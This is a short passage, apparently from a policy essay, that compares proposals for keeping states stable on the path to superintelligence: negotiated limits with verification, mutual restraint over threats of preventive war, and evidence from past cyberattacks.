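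Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can use the time to agree on limits and ways to verify them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather start with mutual restraint and resilience than with threats of preventive war. The Cato Institute's count of past cyberattacks gives some reason to prefer his approach, since very few won even a temporary concession, and only alongside negotiations or other pressure.
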